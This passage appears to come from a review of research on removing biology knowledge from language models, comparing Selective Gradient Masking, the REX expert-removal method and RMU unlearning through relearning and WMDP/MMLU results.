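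The first test used English and Spanish children's stories, with 1 attention head in 32 and 64 neurons in 2,048 reserved for Spanish. Spanish text left unlabelled still mostly updated the reserved weights, presumably because those weights already processed Spanish. The method therefore removed more Spanish than filtering did at every rate of missed labels above zero, although the resulting models were somewhat worse at English. The share of Spanish that leaked into the other weights fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters.

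In a larger test, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and removed biology. The method made training on general knowledge about 6% less efficient. The next table shows how much biology text each restricted model then needed to match an unrestricted one.

| Method | Tokens needed to relearn biology |
|---|---|
| RMU after ordinary pretraining | 13 million |
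| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and earth science | 92 million |
| Selective Gradient Masking | 92 million |

Removing the reserved weights left the model as slow to relearn biology as the strictest filter did. By this measure, those weights held nearly everything the model had learned about biology in pretraining. The drawback is that the developer must choose the subject before pretraining begins.

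Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, try to avoid that restriction by moving a finished model's knowledge of a subject into new parts that can be removed. Their method, REX, works on mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small sub-networks called experts and a router picks a few of them for each token. They add eight experts to every such layer, copied from the existing experts that are used more for text on the subject than for general text, and weaken the originals. Text on the subject then updates only the new experts and general text updates only the old ones, while extra loss terms train the router to send each kind of text to its own experts. Removing the new experts should then remove the knowledge. Because some of it remains elsewhere in the model, they follow the removal with a light round of RMU.

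They tested REX on three models with a mixture-of-experts design, and then trained the results on 250 million tokens of general instructions with the life-science material taken out. These are the scores on the WMDP biology questions, where guessing gives 25%:

| | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2% | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| REX, new experts kept | 80.8% | 61.9% | 71.0% |
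| REX, new experts removed | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |
| REX, new experts removed after further training | 42.8% | 55.0% | 41.3% |
| RMU alone | 44.1% | 37.4% | 29.2% |
| RMU alone, after further training | 78.3% | 82.0% | 60.8% |

The rows for RMU alone are strong evidence of suppression. Qwen3.5 could hardly have learned enough biology from general instructions without life-science material to raise its score by 34 points, so most of that knowledge must still have been in its weights.

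REX did much better, but part of its effect also comes from RMU. On Intern-S2, removing the new experts lowered the score only from 79.4% to 64.3% before the RMU step. Removing the same number of randomly chosen original experts left the score at 78.9%, so the new experts did carry knowledge of the subject. After further training, the score was 55.0%, not far below 64.3%, which suggests that some of what RMU had hidden came back.

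General ability fell a little. Removing the experts lowered Qwen3.5's MMLU score by 2.9 points. Earlier steps had also lowered it, so the reduced model scored 5.2 points below the original. Biology and health questions make up 15% of MMLU but accounted for 57% to 75% of the losses across the three models.

The comparison after further training favours REX in one respect. Jin and colleagues trained the complete model, with the new experts in place to absorb any updates about the subject, and then removed those experts. The baselines had no such part to remove. The figures therefore apply only when a developer does the further training before removing the experts and releasing the model. They don't show how quickly the reduced model would relearn the subject.
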